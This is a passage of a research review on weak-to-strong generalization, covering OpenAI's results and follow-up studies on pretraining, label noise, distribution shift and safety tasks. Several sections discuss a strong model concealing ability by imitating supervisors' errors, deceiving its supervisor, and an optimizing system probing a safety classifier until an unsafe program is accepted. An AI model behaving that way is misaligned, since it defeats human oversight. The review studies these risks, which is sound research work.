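| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

A student can therefore outperform its supervisor on a task for which it has never seen an answer. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* repeated the experiment with AlexNet and ViT-B/8 and also found that the student outperformed its supervisor. The student reached 66.8%, compared with 54.9% for the supervisor and a ceiling of 74.5%, which gives a PGR of about 61%. The PGRs from these two very similar experiments differ by almost 20 points, so the exact figure is not very reliable.

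The image experiment doesn't show how much leakage raised PGR on the 22 datasets, because it changed the data, the models and the training method at once. AlexNet and DINO also learned in very different ways, so AlexNet's mistakes may have been unusually hard for the student to copy. And the task was to recognize things that people can already name, which is still far from requiring knowledge that no person has.

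### What pretraining has to supply

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its pretraining, from two families of openly available language models, Pythia and OLMo. Students began to outperform their supervisors only later in pretraining, a change that Yao and colleagues describe as a phase transition. Students also did better when the model represented concepts as straight-line directions in its activations, which fits the idea that weak labels work best on tasks a model already represents clearly.

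They also prove a result for a simplified model. The true answer depends on how far an input points in one particular direction, v\*, and the student has to find this direction. Let w be the student's current direction and D its distance from v\*. Near the truth, the gradient of the loss on the weak labels satisfies

⟨gradient, w − v\*⟩ ≥ μD² − φD

where μ measures how steeply the loss curves and φ limits how far the supervisor's errors can distort the gradient. The right-hand side is positive whenever D is greater than φ/μ. At such distances the gradient pulls the student toward the truth, even though the labels are partly wrong. Closer in, the guarantee lapses. The student therefore improves at first and then stalls at a level that depends on the supervisor's bias.

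All this applies only if the student starts close enough to the true direction, v\*. For three common types of network, the proof covers starting points within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of v\*, depending on the type, and simulations suggest that up to about 50 degrees can work. In 10,000 dimensions, a random starting direction typically has a correlation of around 0.01 with v\*, which puts it more than 89 degrees away, so pretraining has to bring the student within range.

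The theory assumes a task too hard to learn from scratch, so the failure without pretraining partly follows from that assumption. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that other theoretical studies have found gains without pretraining under special conditions. Their experiments are consistent with OpenAI's account of why the students on the 22 datasets improved, but they don't resolve the objection about leakage, because a later checkpoint has learned more about the world and has also been trained on more answers to test-like questions.

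### Wrong labels in the datasets

Every result on the suite depends on labels that OpenAI took from the datasets' creators. Burns and colleagues don't estimate how many labels are wrong in each dataset. The error rate is especially likely to be high in Twitter Sentiment, where most labels probably come from emoticons.

Random errors in the test labels do less damage than one might expect. If a share ε of the labels in each class is wrong at random, a model with a true accuracy of a gets a measured accuracy of

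ε + (1 − 2ε)a

If 10% of the test labels are wrong, true accuracies of 60%, 75% and 80% for the supervisor, student and ceiling are measured as 58%, 70% and 74%. PGR is still 0.75, because every difference shrinks by the same factor, but the narrower gap between supervisor and ceiling makes it noisier.

Labeling errors that follow a pattern are more of a problem. Suppose a dataset's labelers tended to accept any politely worded excuse. The strong ceiling would learn this bias from its training labels and score well on a test set that shares it. A student that judged excuses on their merits would often be marked wrong for rejecting polite but bad ones, so its PGR would be too low.

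More broadly, the "true" answer on most of the suite is whatever a person wrote down, so a model that perfectly predicted human answers would score 100%. Where people are mistaken, a superhuman model could either predict their answer or give the right one, and scores on the suite don't show which it would do.

### Supervisors that are easy to imitate

A model that has read enough human writing will probably be very good at predicting people's opinions, including mistaken ones. If people train it on their own judgments, it may fit the labels most easily by predicting what its supervisors think. Alignment researchers call such a model a "human simulator". The student models in OpenAI's study had no comparable training in predicting small language models, and the larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. With human supervisors, larger students might copy more of them.

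Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case of this in the experiment described earlier, where every item included the supervisor's answer. Average PGR fell almost to zero, even with the confidence loss.

A real student would normally have to infer its supervisor's judgment, which is harder than reading it in the prompt, so the experiment is close to a worst case. But it shows that a student can have all the ability it needs and still show almost none of it, and that the confidence loss, OpenAI's best method on the suite, doesn't reliably fix this.

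The paper doesn't fully answer this objection. It proposes having third-grade children supervise the strongest available models and checking whether the results look similar. The supervisors' errors would then be human, and adults would still know the right answers. Burns and colleagues also note that methods for limiting how closely a student fits its labels, which didn't help on the suite, could matter more when the student can easily copy its supervisor.

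*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* acknowledges a related weakness in its own experiments, where the supervisor and student differ only in size. Future models may also differ from their supervisors in how they reason and plan. The method relies on estimating which questions the strong model can answer, and Lang, Huang and Li warn that these estimates might be unreliable if the model deceives its supervisor.

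### Yes-or-no questions and open-ended work

Each item in the suite is fairly short and has two possible labels, one of which is marked correct. People supervising a very capable system might instead have to judge a research plan or a large program without being given the correct answer.

Burns and colleagues hope to draw out abilities that can be framed as yes-or-no questions, such as judging whether some code has a security hole, whether a statement is true, or whether a model did what the user asked. The suite's yes-or-no format is therefore less limiting than it may seem. A classifier that answered such questions reliably could serve as a reward model, which scores another model's outputs during training.

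A classifier is more likely to fail when the model it evaluates is optimizing for a high score. Wrongly accepting only 1% of unsafe programs would be an excellent result on an ordinary test set. But if a system tries 500 different unsafe programs and the classifier's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%. The suite doesn't test this, because its questions don't change in response to the classifier. Burns and colleagues list it as future work.

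The confidence loss also depends on the yes/no format. Its threshold assumes a known share of "yes" answers in each batch, which the OpenAI paper says is practical only when there are few possible labels. The team tried a variant that might suit open-ended answers better. It sets the training target for each answer in proportion to the product of the supervisor's and the student's probabilities. If the supervisor gives "yes" 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the products are 0.18 for "yes" and 0.28 for "no", so the target for "yes" is 0.18/0.46, or about 0.39. In early experiments on two NLP tasks, this variant consistently beat naive finetuning but did much worse than the confidence loss. The PGR of nearly 80% on the suite may therefore be hard to reproduce on tasks where a model writes its own answers.

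### Safety, toxicity and privacy policies

In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (2024, presented at a workshop in 2025), Ye, Xiao and Hui aimed to replace ordinary classification with tasks closer to alignment, but two of their three tasks are still yes-or-no questions.

In the safety task, the model judges whether a prompt is unsafe. GPT-2-small supervised GPT-2-medium on 6,421 unsafe and 5,047 safe prompts. The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling 0.863, for a PGR of 0.181. Having several supervisors vote on the labels raised the student's score to 0.754, but PGR fell slightly, to 0.174, because the supervisors improved more than the student. The paper calls the improvement from voting significant, but a change of 0.004 hardly justifies that description. The models could also have learned to recognize differences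 in writing style instead of safety, because the researchers had ChatGPT write safe prompts when their sources had too few.

The toxicity task is a real departure from the suite. GPT-1 and GPT-2 models continue a piece of text, and an automatic tool rates how toxic the result is. Average toxicity was 0.259 for the weak model, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling, with lower scores being better. The paper reports a PGR of 0.373, but its own formula gives

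(0.222 − 0.259) / (0.200 − 0.259) = 0.63

The printed PGR is the share of the gap that remained, 0.022/0.059, rather than the share recovered. Ye and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a model's size has little effect on how toxic its text is, so even the corrected PGR is hard to interpret as a gain in ability.

In the legal task, the model classifies an excerpt from a privacy policy as relevant or irrelevant to a question. The paper reports an improvement over the supervisor but shows the results only in a chart.

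Students did better than their supervisors in all three results, as they did on the suite. The safety PGR is below OpenAI's median of about 25% for its smallest supervisor and largest student, but the safety result used models so small and close in size that the comparison means little.

### Eight abilities in one student

OpenAI finetuned a separate student for each dataset, but a useful assistant needs many abilities. In *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) trained students on eight tasks together. The tasks included school mathematics, planning a robot's actions, checking facts, and three datasets from the suite (SciQ, OpenBookQA and MCTACO). They used Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly.

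Students trained on all eight tasks did about as well as students trained on one task each, and both kinds outperformed their supervisors on average. When the researchers made the labels for some tasks worse by taking them from a smaller supervisor, performance on the other tasks hardly changed. So OpenAI's results probably don't depend much on training on one dataset at a time.

Naive training with the 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor had a PGR of about 30%. This fits the general pattern on the suite, except that PGR fell slightly as the student grew to 7 billion parameters, while on OpenAI's NLP tasks it rose with student size.

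Zhou and colleagues raised PGR to about 50% by selecting the weak labels:

1. They trained a student on all the weak labels and had it answer the same questions again.
2. They trained another model to distinguish answers on which supervisor and student agreed from the student's answers where they disagreed.
3. They used this model to pick out the weak labels most likely to be useful.
4. They trained the final student on all the weak labels first and then on the selected ones.

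Simply retraining a student on its own answers made it worse. EleutherAI had also found no consistent benefit from repeated relabeling on its version of the suite.

The study partly answers the objection about task type, because one student has to handle very different kinds of question. It does not address leakage, because all eight datasets were public by 2021, well before the Qwen-1.5 models were released.

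### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

On the suite, the supervisor always labels the same kind of data it trained on, but people supervising a superhuman model would often have to judge things unlike anything they had learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* imitates this by training the supervisor on one kind of data and having it label another. In one task, the supervisor labels the sentiment of Amazon reviews written by people whose reviews it hasn't seen. In another, it learns from Indian medical exams and labels questions from American ones.

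The table shows results for naive training, with accuracies in percent.

| Task and models | Data to label | Weak | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Llama 1B to 8B | Familiar | 69.7 | 70.2 | 71.3 | 31.0% |
| Reviews, Llama 1B to 8B | Unfamiliar | 68.2 | 68.6 | 72.2 | 10.9% |
| Reviews, Qwen 0.5B to 7B | Familiar | 67.7 | 68.6 | 69.4 | 52.6% |
| Reviews, Qwen 0.5B to 7B | Unfamiliar | 66.3 | 67.7 | 70.8 | 30.4% |
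| Reviews, Qwen 0.5B to 14B | Unfamiliar | 66.3 | 71.0 | 75.7 | 49.7% |
| Medical exams, Qwen 0.5B to Meditron 7B | Unfamiliar | 25.7 | 26.0 | 27.6 | 17.9% |
| Medical exams, Qwen 0.5B to Meditron 70B | Unfamiliar | 25.7 | 27.6 | 36.4 | 17.5% |

PGR was about 20 points lower on unfamiliar reviews because the gap between supervisor and ceiling more than doubled, not because the students gained less. The Llama student gained about half a point in both cases, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student gained 0.9 points on familiar reviews and 1.4 on unfamiliar ones. The students on unfamiliar data also had more training examples, so the differences may not be due to familiarity alone.

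Every student in the table did better than its supervisor, as on the suite. The larger Qwen student also had a higher PGR than the smaller one, as OpenAI's results would suggest. The medical results are weak evidence because the supervisor scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

The study's own method, RAVEN, combines three supervisors that differ only in their random starting points. The student first trains on examples where all three agree. Training then alternates between adjusting the student and adjusting each supervisor's weight, so that the better supervisors can count for more. RAVEN helped least where the student was furthest ahead of its supervisors. On unfamiliar reviews, it raised PGR to 74.6% for the Llama student and 85.9% for the smaller Qwen student. For the larger Qwen student, PGR rose only from 49.7% to 53.6%, and for the 70-billion-parameter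 medical model from 17.5% to 19.0%.

The researchers also tested open-ended writing. A small Qwen model learned which of two replies people found more helpful, and then judged which replies were less harmful. The data came from Anthropic's HH, which isn't part of the suite. A larger Qwen model then trained to write replies like those the small model preferred, and GPT-4o judged the results. The weak model won 59.8% of comparisons, the student 61.4% and the ceiling 67.0%, a PGR of 21.8%. When the small model had learned from comparisons about harmlessness instead, PGR was similar, at 23.3%. These PGRs are higher than the roughly 10% that OpenAI usually got in reward modeling, but they measure the quality of written replies as judged by another AI model, whereas OpenAI's measure accuracy in predicting people's choices.

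Naive training did active harm only with images. When AlexNet labeled ImageNet photographs altered with 19 kinds of corruption, the DINO student ended up less accurate than AlexNet on 11 of those kinds.
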